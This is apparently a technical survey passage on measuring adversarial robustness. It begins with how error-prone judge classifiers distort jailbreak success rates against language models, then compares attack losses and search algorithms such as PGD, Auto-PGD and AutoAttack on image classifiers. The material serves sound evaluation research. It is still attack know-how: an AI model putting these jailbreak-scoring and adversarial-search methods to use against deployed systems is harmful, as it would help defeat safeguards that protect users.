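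Suppose the judge flags a share a of the harmless answers and misses a share b of the harmful ones. If the attack really gets harmful answers to a share R″ of the requests, the expected estimate is

(1 − b)R″ + a(1 − R″)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Under this formula, the estimate is too high whenever the true rate is below a/(a + b), which is 75% when a = 30% and b = 10%. With these values, if a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests and the attack finds all of them, so that R = R″ = 5%, the evaluator should expect to report 33%.

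With an exact test, extra search attempts can only bring the estimate closer to R, but with a fallible judge they also add chances for a harmless answer to be counted as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, 100 attempts on a perfectly safe model will produce at least one false success 63% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how much this matters, using 6,642 answers that people had labelled for harmfulness. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four published judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, one of the four, correctly judged only 45% of one model's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of another's. The study then multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In its lead example,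 the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most likely to be harmful, so a judge's mistakes are especially likely to inflate its reported success rate.

The "coin flip" in the title needs some qualification, because people labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged. This excludes most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the accuracy figures describe hard cases rather than a typical evaluation. Precision is less affected, since false successes come from flagged answers by definition. The correction leaves out harmful answers that the judge missed, so it may lower the success rates too far.

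Judges did much better on other samples. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two human-labelled sets, and the best one wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless answers in one set and 3.9% in the other. The HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time on the set that included refusals. The same classifier did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so the difference must come from the answers and the labelling rules. Judges can also err mainly by missing successful attacks. After a second, blind review of the disagreements between people and its judge, the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) confirmed 58 missed successes and 8 false ones.

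An evaluator who knows a and b can solve the formula for R″, as Lee and colleagues recommend, but error rates measured on one set of answers may not hold on another. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of the harmless answers in a human-labelled set and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any large collection, even one with no harmful answers. It flagged only 18.65% of the benchmark's answers under attack, so solving for the true rate gives an impossible value of −42%.

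A safer remedy is to have people check every answer the judge flags, and to count only the ones they confirm. If their verdicts are right, this removes the judge's false alarms and the estimate is a lower bound again. The judge's misses still lower it, as a weak search would.

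## Choosing the loss that guides the search

An evaluator can usually change the surrogate loss by editing a few lines of code. The margin and some other losses have no loss error, but gradient search sometimes finds fewer misclassifications with one of these losses than with a loss that lacks this guarantee.

### When the highest loss is always an error

For a given label, a list of logits is correct if the label's logit is strictly larger than all the others, and an error otherwise. Suppose a surrogate loss is higher for every error than for every correct list. If a perturbation set contains an input e that the classifier gets wrong, the loss at the exact maximiser x′ is at least the loss at e, which is higher than the loss of any correct list. The classifier is therefore also wrong at x′, so R′ equals R and the loss error is zero.

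This separation condition is sufficient but not necessary. A particular network produces only some lists of logits within a perturbation set, and a loss may separate those without separating all possible lists. Evaluators rarely know which lists occur, so the general condition is more useful.

The cross-entropy fails it as soon as there are three classes. The thresholds given earlier for ten classes, ln 2 and ln 10, become ln 2 and ln K for K classes. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, show this by writing the loss as

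cross-entropy = ln(1 + sum over wrong classes i of e^(zᵢ − z_y))

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and zᵢ that of a wrong one. Each of the K − 1 terms in the sum is below 1 if the prediction is correct, and at least one is 1 or more if it is wrong. Neither limit can be improved. A correct prediction with nearly equal logits comes as close to ln K as one likes, and a tie between the correct class and one wrong class comes close to ln 2 if the other logits are very low.

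| Number of classes K | Certainly correct below | Certainly wrong from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 100 (CIFAR-100) | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | 0.69 | 6.91 |

The inconclusive range between the two thresholds grows with the number of classes, so a result about binary classifiers may say little about ImageNet.

Robey and colleagues give an example similar to input B in the previous section. The probabilities are nearly uniform at the harmless point, and two classes share almost all the probability at the error. As the number of classes increases, the loss at the harmless point can grow without limit, while the loss at the error stays near ln 2.

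Real networks produce such pairs too, though less extreme ones. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, print the outputs of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network for two altered versions of the same image, both within 8/255 of it:

| | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attack | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Right |
| Successful attack | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Wrong |

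To estimate how common this is, Liu and colleagues collected the images on which PGD with the cross-entropy failed but another attack succeeded. For each of the three networks they report figures for, there were 173 to 215 such images, depending on the other attack. The cross-entropy was on average 0.10 to 0.20 higher at the correctly classified point PGD returned than at the misclassified point it had missed. They estimate the overall frequency at 1.5% to 3%.

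That probably overestimates the loss error. The difference was positive on average but may not have been positive for every image, and some perturbation sets may contain another error with an even higher cross-entropy that PGD failed to reach. Still, PGD typically reached a higher cross-entropy than that of the known error, so running it for longer would not necessarily have helped.

### The margin, one wrong class at a time

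The Carlini-Wagner loss, named after two researchers who compared seven attack losses in 2017, is the margin with its sign reversed:

CW = (largest logit of a wrong class) − z_y

It is negative for every correct prediction and zero or positive for every error, so it satisfies the separation condition with a threshold of 0. Any strictly increasing function of it also satisfies the condition.

The formula has a practical drawback, which is that the strongest wrong class can change from one point to the next, and the gradient then jumps. Robey and colleagues avoid this in their Proposition 1 by treating each wrong class j separately. For each one, the attacker maximises zⱼ − z_y over the perturbation set, and afterwards keeps the best of the K − 1 results. Nothing is lost, because the order in which one maximises over classes and over points makes no difference. If the best value is positive,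 the attacker has found an error, and if it is negative, no error exists. (At exactly zero Robey and colleagues see no error, while the strict rule sees one.)

One example of the method uses a linear classifier that gives an input (a, b) the logits −b, −a and a. The input is (0, −1), its correct class is the first, and the ℓ2 limit on the perturbation is 0.8, so every maximum can be calculated exactly.

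| What the attacker maximises | Point found | Logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Right |
| z₂ − z₁ | (−0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, 0.57, −0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |
| z₃ − z₁ | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

In a three-class example, an attacker maximizing the cross-entropy uses the whole perturbation budget to lower the correct logit, which brings both wrong classes closer but puts neither ahead. An attacker targeting one wrong class also moves the input toward that class and away from the other wrong class, and this is enough to cause an error.

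When the search uses the margin as its loss, all the remaining error in the risk estimate comes from the search itself. This guarantee holds only if the search targets every wrong class. An attack that targets only class 2 may miss an input that the model misclassifies as class 3.

### How confidence hides the gradient

The behaviour of a loss under gradient search depends on its slope, which the separation condition ignores. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input as

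−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + sum over wrong classes i of pᵢ∇zᵢ

where the p's are the softmax probabilities. Since the wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, this equals the sum of pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y). Each term points in the direction in which one wrong class gains on the correct class fastest, and its weight is that class's probability. If the network is very confident in the correct class, all the weights are close to zero.

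Under an ℓ∞ limit, PGD normally uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so a gradient a million times smaller produces the same step. But rounding can remove terms from the gradient. If the correct logit is 20 above its only serious rival, the rival's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer stores p_y as exactly 1 and the ∇z_y term disappears from the formula. If the gap is 110, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, so the computed gradient is zero in every coordinate and PGD stays where it started.

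Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves R unchanged, and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy for 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits was enough to make the measured robust accuracy much more realistic. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PGD left the same defence with 79.12% accuracy when it used the cross-entropy and 40.07% when it used the CW loss.

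Rescaling also affects the loss error, as it did for input B. Multiplying the logits by a large enough number makes one term dominate the sum in the cross-entropy, so maximising the loss amounts to minimising the margin. Dividing them by a large number makes the softmax nearly uniform, so the attacker lowers the correct logit relative to the average of all the logits, which may not cause a misclassification. An evaluator who picks one scale for a whole network therefore has to balance the loss error against rounding error.

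### Losses that ignore the scale

Croce and Hein's own solution is the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest logit of a wrong class) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The numerator is the margin, so the loss is negative for correct predictions and positive for errors, apart from ties. Le and colleagues set the loss to zero when the denominator is zero, and with that convention it satisfies the separation condition. The loss requires at least three classes.

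Take the photograph of a cat with logits 4.1 for cat, 3.2 for dog and −1.0 for ship. The DLR loss is −0.9/5.1 = −0.18. Multiplying all three logits by the same number changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor:

| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Cross-entropy | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.00012 | −0.18 |
| 100 | 90 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | −0.18 |

Rescaling the logits changes the size of the CW loss but not the signs of its gradient. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle make it fail too.

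The denominator of the DLR loss is meant to favour points where the two largest logits are close together and the third is well below. But a search can also raise the loss by lowering the logit of a class that would not have been predicted anyway. If the logit for ship fell from −1.0 to −10, for example, the loss would rise from −0.18 to −0.06 with no change in the margin.

Croce and Hein ran a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size against 43 models with ℓ∞ defences. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with the cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. On individual models, the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For ℓ2 defences, the choice of loss made little difference.

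Yu and colleagues instead keep the cross-entropy and rescale the logits at every step. An earlier loss by Yu and Xu, called MIFPE (from "minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), divides all the logits by the gap between the largest two, so that this gap becomes 1. The 2025 paper asks whether 1 is the best value. While the prediction is still correct, the most important part of the gradient is

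c(1 − p₁)∇(z₂ − z₁)

Multiplying all the logits by c gives the leading class a probability p₁. If rounding can disturb the result by at most a fixed amount, the relative error is smallest when c(1 − p₁) is largest. This product is small when c is small, and also when c is large, because 1 − p₁ then approaches zero. If only two classes matter, the product is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), where t = c(z₁ − z₂) is the gap between the two largest logits, z₁ and z₂, after scaling. It peaks at about t = 1.28. The new loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes the best t from the current logits before each step.

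At t = 1 the product is only about 3% below its peak, so the refinement could not have gained much. The derivation is also rough, since rounding errors usually shrink along with the numbers involved. Yu and colleagues tested the refinement on 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ limit, and it lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with MIFPE. The gain over plain cross-entropy is much larger, as this selection of networks shows. Each figure is the accuracy after 100 steps of PGD, except in the last column.

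| Training method | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovering limits (largest network) | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| Neural level sets (Atzmon) | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

The CW loss found fewer errors than the cross-entropy on three of the 15 networks. Only the CW loss is free of loss error, so the difference must come from the search. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) plausibly suggest in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that a search using the cross-entropy explores the directions of all the wrong classes at once, while one using the CW loss follows only the wrong class that currently scores highest and can get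 stuck on it.

The CW loss also beat DLR on all 15, whereas DLR did better on average in Croce and Hein's comparison. Their models included several defences with masked gradients, and a few of those can strongly affect an average. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the two losses usually give results within a point of each other.

Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the cross-entropy to floating-point error. This explanation fits the Atzmon defence but is hard to believe for networks with small logits. In the pair of outputs from Liu and colleagues, the largest logits are 1.4 and 3.4, and rounding at that size is negligible. More likely, the rescaling helps by reducing the loss error. Leaving ties aside, once the gap between the two largest logits is 1, the cross-entropy is at most ln(1 + (K − 1)/e) for a correct prediction and at least ln(1 + e) for an error. For ten classes,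 this shrinks the inconclusive range from 0.69–2.30 to 1.31–1.46, and for eight or fewer the range vanishes. Rescaling Liu and colleagues' two outputs changes the cross-entropy from 1.196 to 0.46 for the harmless point and from 1.057 to 1.32 for the error, which puts them in the right order.

Neither explanation accounts for the result on the network trained with MMA, where T-MIFPE's estimate was more than 7 points above AutoAttack's. On the other 14 networks, the two estimates were within 0.4 points of each other.

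### Aiming at every class in turn

Targeted losses try to turn the prediction into one chosen class t. The simplest is z_t − z_y, the quantity that Robey and colleagues maximise for each class. Croce and Hein's targeted version of DLR is

−(z_y − z_t) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits)

The new denominator is necessary because, when the target ranks third, the old denominator equals the numerator. The loss would then be constant at −1, with zero gradient.

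The targeted cross-entropy, ln p_t, lacks the guarantee even if the attacker tries every class, because it depends only on the target class's probability. It is higher when the target class has probability 0.45 and the correct class 0.50 than when they have 0.40 and 0.30, although only the second case is an error.

Robey and colleagues turned their proposition into an attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack". For each wrong class j, it maximises zⱼ − z_y with the RMSprop optimiser, then returns the point with the highest value across all classes. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, BETA with 30 steps and no restarts gave robust accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 points above those of AutoAttack, which uses more steps and restarts. BETA was also about five times faster on average.

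The same comparison includes Croce and Hein's targeted attack, also with 30 steps. It was at least as strong as BETA on all nine networks, with a lead of up to 0.13 points. Both attacks target one class at a time and use losses that directly compare that class's logit with the correct class's logit. These shared features probably matter more than whether the loss has a denominator.

Running one search per wrong class takes nine searches for CIFAR-10 but 999 for ImageNet. AutoAttack uses nine targets, so with 1,000 classes it leaves 990 wrong classes untried. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) proposes a method that needs fewer searches, for attackers who see only the classifier's outputs. The attack begins without a target and soon fixes on the leading wrong class, after a median of 12.5 iterations in one attack and 141 in another. In these tests it only had to pick a class it could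 reach, not the best one. The paper argues that the method then closely approximates the margin loss, provided the chosen class remains the leading wrong class. But the attack maximises only p_t, so it omits the part of the margin loss that lowers the correct class's score, and it can fail in the same way as the targeted cross-entropy.

### Letting a computer design the loss

Xia and colleagues searched for losses automatically. Their program builds formulas from the logits, a vector that marks the correct class, and the constants 0 and 1. It combines these inputs with twelve operations, including addition, multiplication, exponentials, logarithms, maxima and the softmax, nested up to 25 levels.

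The search imitates evolution, starting with 100 random formulas and running for 50 generations. In each generation, it picks the best formula from each of several randomly drawn groups of three, swaps parts between the winners and makes random changes. A formula's fitness is R″, the share of 1,000 images on which 10 steps of PGD with that formula as the loss cause an error. Formulas that produce invalid numbers get a fitness of zero. Fitness measured this way depends on how easy a loss is to climb as well as on whether it peaks at inputs that cause errors.

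Xia and colleagues ran the search on ten adversarially trained networks and retested the best formulas with 100 steps on the full test sets. These formulas gave measured robust accuracy 0.2 to 1.6 points lower than the best of the cross-entropy, CW and DLR losses did. Of 90 independent searches on six of the networks, 65 beat the best hand-designed loss.

They then simplified the results into five readable formulas and tested them on seven other networks, at limits of 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255. The best formula improved on the best hand-designed loss by 0.8 to 2.4 points, and only 3 of the 210 measurements were worse than those for the hand-designed losses. The comparison slightly favors the new formulas, because it compares the best of ten new combinations of loss and attack with the best of five old ones, none of which was targeted.

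Four of these networks also appear in Yu and colleagues' tests, identifiable by their training methods and their accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255 the measured robust accuracies were:

| Network | Best hand-designed loss | Best searched loss | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data (Carmon) | 60.60% | 59.80% | 59.70% | 59.53% |
| Pre-training (Hendrycks) | 56.39% | 55.13% | 55.09% | 54.92% |
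| Overfitting study (Rice) | 55.33% | 53.80% | 53.66% | 53.42% |
| Fast training (Wong) | 45.91% | 43.61% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

The two papers ran PGD differently, so the small gap between the searched losses and T-MIFPE is little evidence that either is better. Both find most of the errors that AutoAttack finds but an untargeted hand-designed loss misses.

The plots described earlier suggest that the improvement comes from closer agreement with the 0-1 loss and an easier search. Xia and colleagues observe that two of the formulas rise smoothly where the 0-1 loss jumps.

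The formulas themselves favour the second reason. One of the three best is

exp(−max(softmax(p + 2 softmax(5p))))

where p is the list of logits. It doesn't contain the correct label at all. Maximising it means making the classifier less confident in whichever class is leading, so an exact maximiser looks for the most undecided point, whether or not the prediction there is wrong. For input B in the four-input example, this loss is 0.86 at the harmless point with nearly uniform probabilities and 0.53 at the error. It has the same loss error there as the cross-entropy.

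This loss works without the label because PGD starts from a correct prediction, so lowering the leading class's confidence moves the input towards a decision boundary. Beyond the boundary, the leading class is wrong, and lowering its confidence pushes the input back. Testing every visited point is therefore especially important with this loss, since the last one may be correctly classified again. Another of the three best formulas also omits the label.

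### Recent losses

Xie and colleagues replace the logits in the margin with probabilities, which gives the probability margin loss p_max − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_max is the largest probability of a wrong class. Like the CW loss, it is negative for correct predictions and zero or positive for errors, so it has no loss error. The two losses differ in their gradients. The CW loss is the sum of the ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p_y, and a targeted one, ln p_max, and its gradient weights both terms equally. The gradient of the probability margin loss weights the ordinary term by p_y and the targeted term by p_max.

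Xie and colleagues report that an attack built on this loss outperformed other single attacks on highly ranked RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Part of the improvement may come from the search procedure, which they took from an earlier attack. It uses only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of 100 steps. The loss also brings back the problem that the cross-entropy has with confident networks. When p_y is close to 1, both probabilities are almost flat and rounding can erase the gradient.

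Liu and colleagues aim for the same difference of probabilities but argue that maximising it directly tends to end in a local maximum. Their attack, SDM, works in stages that each start from the previous result. It begins by lowering p_y, which has the same exact maximiser as the cross-entropy. Later stages use a ratio which, as long as the attack is failing, is essentially

(p_max − p_y) / (p_max − n-th largest probability)

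The numerator is negative, so the loss rises when the n-th largest probability falls. Each stage uses a larger n, with the aim of taking probability from one minor class after another and leaving more for the strongest wrong class.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained with standard adversarial training, SDM caused errors on 58.79% of the images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 56.55% for PGD, 56.28% for an attack with the CW loss and 57.28% for PGD with automatic step sizes. On networks from three other training methods, it beat plain PGD by about 6 percentage points but the CW attack by only 0.7 to 2.3. The paper describes its results as comparable to AutoAttack's. It also states that SDM was the strongest single attack at every limit tested, but in its own results PGD with automatic step sizes found slightly more errors on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and above.

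All these losses assume that each input has exactly one correct class and its own perturbation limit. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) considers graphs in which each node can have several labels and one perturbation limit covers the whole graph. Its attack lowers the average of σ(±z) over all nodes and classes, where z is the logit, the sign is positive if the label applies and negative if it doesn't, and σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. This average approximates the share of labels the network gets right.

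Adding up margins would be a poor substitute. Suppose an attacker can either give two labels margins of −10 and 1, which causes one error, or give both a margin of −1, which causes two. The sum of the margins is lower for the first attack (−9 against −2), so minimising it would choose the wrong attack. The sum of the σ values is lower for the second (0.54 against 0.73), so minimising it finds both errors. The flatness that makes the cross-entropy unreliable for a confident classifier is useful here because it stops the attacker from working further on labels that are already wrong. But it has the same drawback as before, because a label that the network gets right with great confidence has almost no gradient, even if a small change to the graph would flip it.

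## Choosing and running the attack

The estimate also depends on the algorithm used to maximize the chosen loss. Most evaluators use some version of projected gradient descent (PGD). For a typical adversarially trained network, most well-run versions give a robust accuracy within a few percentage points of the best known estimate. For some networks, however, the number of steps alone changes the result by 50 points.

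### Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD starts from the original input or from a random point in the perturbation set, and then repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
2. Take a step that should raise the loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each coordinate moves by the step size in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is the best move of that size for a linear classifier. Under an ℓ2 limit, the whole input moves by the step size along the gradient.
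3. Project the result back into the perturbation set. Under an ℓ∞ limit, a coordinate more than ε from its original value returns to exactly ε away. Under an ℓ2 limit, a change longer than ε shrinks to length ε. Pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1 also return to the nearest allowed value.
4. Check the prediction, and stop if it is wrong.

If the search finds no error, it stops after a fixed number of steps. The evaluator can then restart it from another random point, and counts the input as an error if any run succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tests small networks on pictures of clothing using a random start, 20 steps of size ε/4 and three restarts, which are typical settings.

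For a worked example, take a two-class classifier on two coordinates. The original input is (0, 0), the ℓ∞ limit is 1, and the margin at a point (a, b) is

(a − 0.8)² + (b + 0.2)² − 0.05

The errors fill a small disc around (0.8, −0.2), about 4% of the square. The attack uses the margin as its loss, so any failure is a search error. Its gradient is (2(a − 0.8), 2(b + 0.2)), and the attacker moves against it, because a lower margin is closer to an error. With a step size of 0.6, the first two steps are:

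| Step | Current point | Gradient of the margin | After the step | After projection | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (−1.6, 0.4) | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.6) | 0.15 |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.6) | (−0.4, −0.8) | (1.2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.03 |

The margin has fallen from 0.63 to 0.03, but the classifier is still right.

### How the settings cause search error

A third step takes the search to (0.4, −0.6), where the margin is 0.27, and a fourth takes it back to (1, 0). The search then alternates between these two points forever, jumping over the disc of errors each time, so extra steps would not help.

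Steps of 0.1 avoid this problem and reach an error at (0.6, −0.2), but only on the sixth step. An evaluator who stopped after five would count the input as robust.

Adding a second wrong class shows why the starting point matters. Its logit is below the correct one by (a + 0.5)² + (b − 0.5)² + 0.1. This gap never falls below 0.1, so the new class causes no errors, but at the original input the gap is 0.60, slightly less than the 0.63 of the first wrong class. A search that starts there and follows the gradient of the margin in steps of 0.1 therefore reaches (−0.5, 0.5) after five steps and stays. A search from a random point in the square reaches the disc of errors about half the time, so the probability that every search misses it is about 13% with three random starts and about 3% with five.

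On real networks, the best step size varies. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 steps and five restarts at three step sizes. These are their robust accuracies for three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network and loss | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, cross-entropy | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| "Free" adversarial training, cross-entropy | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% |
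| Bilateral adversarial training, DLR | 61.40% | 53.79% | 38.23% |

A step of 2ε can cross the whole box. This step size is the worst choice for the first two networks and by far the best for the third, whose gradients are a poor guide to where the errors are. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such a large step as an informed random search.

Too few steps can distort the estimate even more. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the vision transformer ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct predictions under PGD with 10 steps and 8.4% with 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained differently, lost 2 points from the same change. Of the 42 networks in the study, 17 lost at least 20 points. These were ordinary pretrained networks tested at a very small ℓ2 limit of 0.25. Adversarially trained networks usually need fewer steps.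 *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut AutoAttack's gradient searches from 100 steps to 40, dropped one of its four attacks, and reported accuracies only about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

The step size and the number of steps have to be chosen together, because a search that starts at one face of an ℓ∞ box must travel 2ε to reach the opposite face. Ten steps of ε/10 cover only half that distance, while Durgule's 20 steps of ε/4 cover two and a half times that distance.

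A plateau in the loss is weak evidence that the search has found the maximum, though an evaluator might stop there. Durgule justifies the choice of 20 steps this way. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on four networks, the loss levelled off at every step size they tried, each time below the level that a better algorithm reached. In the worked example, too, the best margin stays at 0.03 from the second step onwards.

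Restarts seem to add little on adversarially trained networks. One CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 52.81% when its developers attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack gave 52.84% with much less computation.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed, chooses the step size during the search, so the evaluator has to set only the number of steps. It begins with steps of 2ε to explore the whole set. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step, and does so if either condition holds:

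- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Whenever the search halves the step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far. The checkpoints get closer together as the search goes on. With 100 steps, they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so eight halvings can shrink the step size from 2ε to ε/128. A momentum term mixes each new move with the previous one, weighted three to one.

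The halving rule frees the search that got stuck in the worked example. Suppose the search runs without momentum and reaches a checkpoint after six steps of size 0.6. Four of the six steps lowered the margin. That is less than 75% of them, so the rule halves the step size to 0.3 and returns the search to its best point, (1, 0). The next step leads to (0.7, −0.3), where the margin is −0.03 and the classifier is wrong.

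Auto-PGD does not solve the problem of the harmless second class, because returning to the best point found so far keeps the search in the same region. Solving it requires other starting points or a loss that targets one class at a time.

The probability margin attack of Xie and colleagues uses a step-size schedule fixed in advance. In each of its two stages, the step size falls from 2ε to almost zero along a cosine curve, whether or not the loss is rising. The jump back to 2ε at the start of the second stage gives the search another chance to leave a poor region.

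### Minimum distances, random squares and finite differences

Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) searches for the misclassified input closest to the original, rather than the input with the highest loss. At each step, it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a wrong class as flat near the current point, then moves towards that approximation while staying close to the original input. The evaluator counts an error if the closest misclassified input found is within ε of the original. One run therefore gives an estimate for every ε, whereas PGD needs a new run for each.

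Le and colleagues use a simpler method to find nearby errors. They move from the original input towards each of the leading wrong classes in steps of ε/4 until the prediction changes. They then repeatedly halve the interval between the last correct point and the first error, keeping the half that contains the boundary. On three networks, this method gave robust accuracies 1.5 to 3.1 points higher than AutoAttack did at the usual perturbation limits.

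Square Attack needs no gradient. It picks a square patch of the image at random, shifts the colours in it as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares start large and shrink during the search. On CIFAR-10 it is usually weaker than a good gradient attack, but it was the strongest, or tied for strongest, of AutoAttack's four attacks on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested.

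Random search also becomes more effective with a larger budget. On a CIFAR-10 defence whose output is discontinuous in its input, one run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries reduced accuracy to 20.44%. With ten restarts and 10,000 queries, the attack reduced accuracy to 8.0%, measured on 500 images.

SPSA, or simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, estimates a gradient from the outputs alone. Uesato and colleagues turned this older optimisation method into an attack. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, evaluates the loss f a short distance h away on both sides, and computes

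g = v × [f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / 2h

It averages g over several random vectors, takes a step and projects the result into the perturbation set. In the first worked example, with h = 0.1 at the point (0, 0), the two possible pairs of directions give:

| v | Margin at x + hv | Margin at x − hv | Estimate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.53 | 0.77 | (−1.2, −1.2) |
| (1, −1) | 0.45 | 0.85 | (−2.0, 2.0) |

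Their average is (−1.6, 0.4), which equals the gradient in the first row of the PGD table. With 3,072 coordinates, a few random vectors give only a noisy estimate, so SPSA needs many more evaluations than PGD. But SPSA measures how the loss changes over a finite distance, so it can still work when the network contains an operation with no usable gradient.

### Combining attacks: AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks:

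| Attack | Loss or aim | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | Cross-entropy | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD | Targeted DLR, nine classes | 900 steps |
| FAB | Smallest perturbation, nine classes | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | Random search | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. If eₖ is 1 when attack k finds an error on an image and 0 when it does not, the combined estimate is

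R″ = E [ max over attacks k of eₖ ]

The combined estimate, like the estimate from a single attack, is never higher than R. Adding an attack can raise the maximum on some images but never lower it, so the combined estimate either stays the same or moves closer to R. Replacing one attack with another can lower the estimate, because the old attack may have broken images that the new one does not.

In Croce and Hein's results, the benefit depends heavily on the network. All figures are robust accuracies:

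| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data (Carmon), CIFAR-10 | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Defence with a discontinuous output, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Training on generated attacks (Jang), MNIST | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |

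For the first network, the other three attacks together found an error on just one image in 10,000 that the targeted attack had missed. For the second, FAB was the best single attack, yet the others found errors on 184 images that FAB had missed. An evaluator who kept only the lowest of the four averages would not count those errors. For the third, Square Attack found most of the errors and FAB found none.

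The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of AutoAttack's four attacks. Across 49 networks, it was always within 12 points of the best of the four, while FAB fell short by up to 59 points, Square Attack by up to 70, and Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy by up to 89. AutoAttack as a whole gave a lower accuracy than the defences' developers had reported for 48 of the 49 networks, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. The exception was the network attacked with 180 restarts.

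### How much the loss and the algorithm matter

Croce and Hein also ran fixed-step PGD on the 43 ℓ∞ defences used for the Auto-PGD averages given earlier, with the same number of steps and restarts. The PGD row shows the version with momentum and steps of ε/4, which most often gave the lowest accuracy.

| Algorithm | Cross-entropy | Margin (CW) | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-step PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
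| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |
| Difference in points | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.94 |

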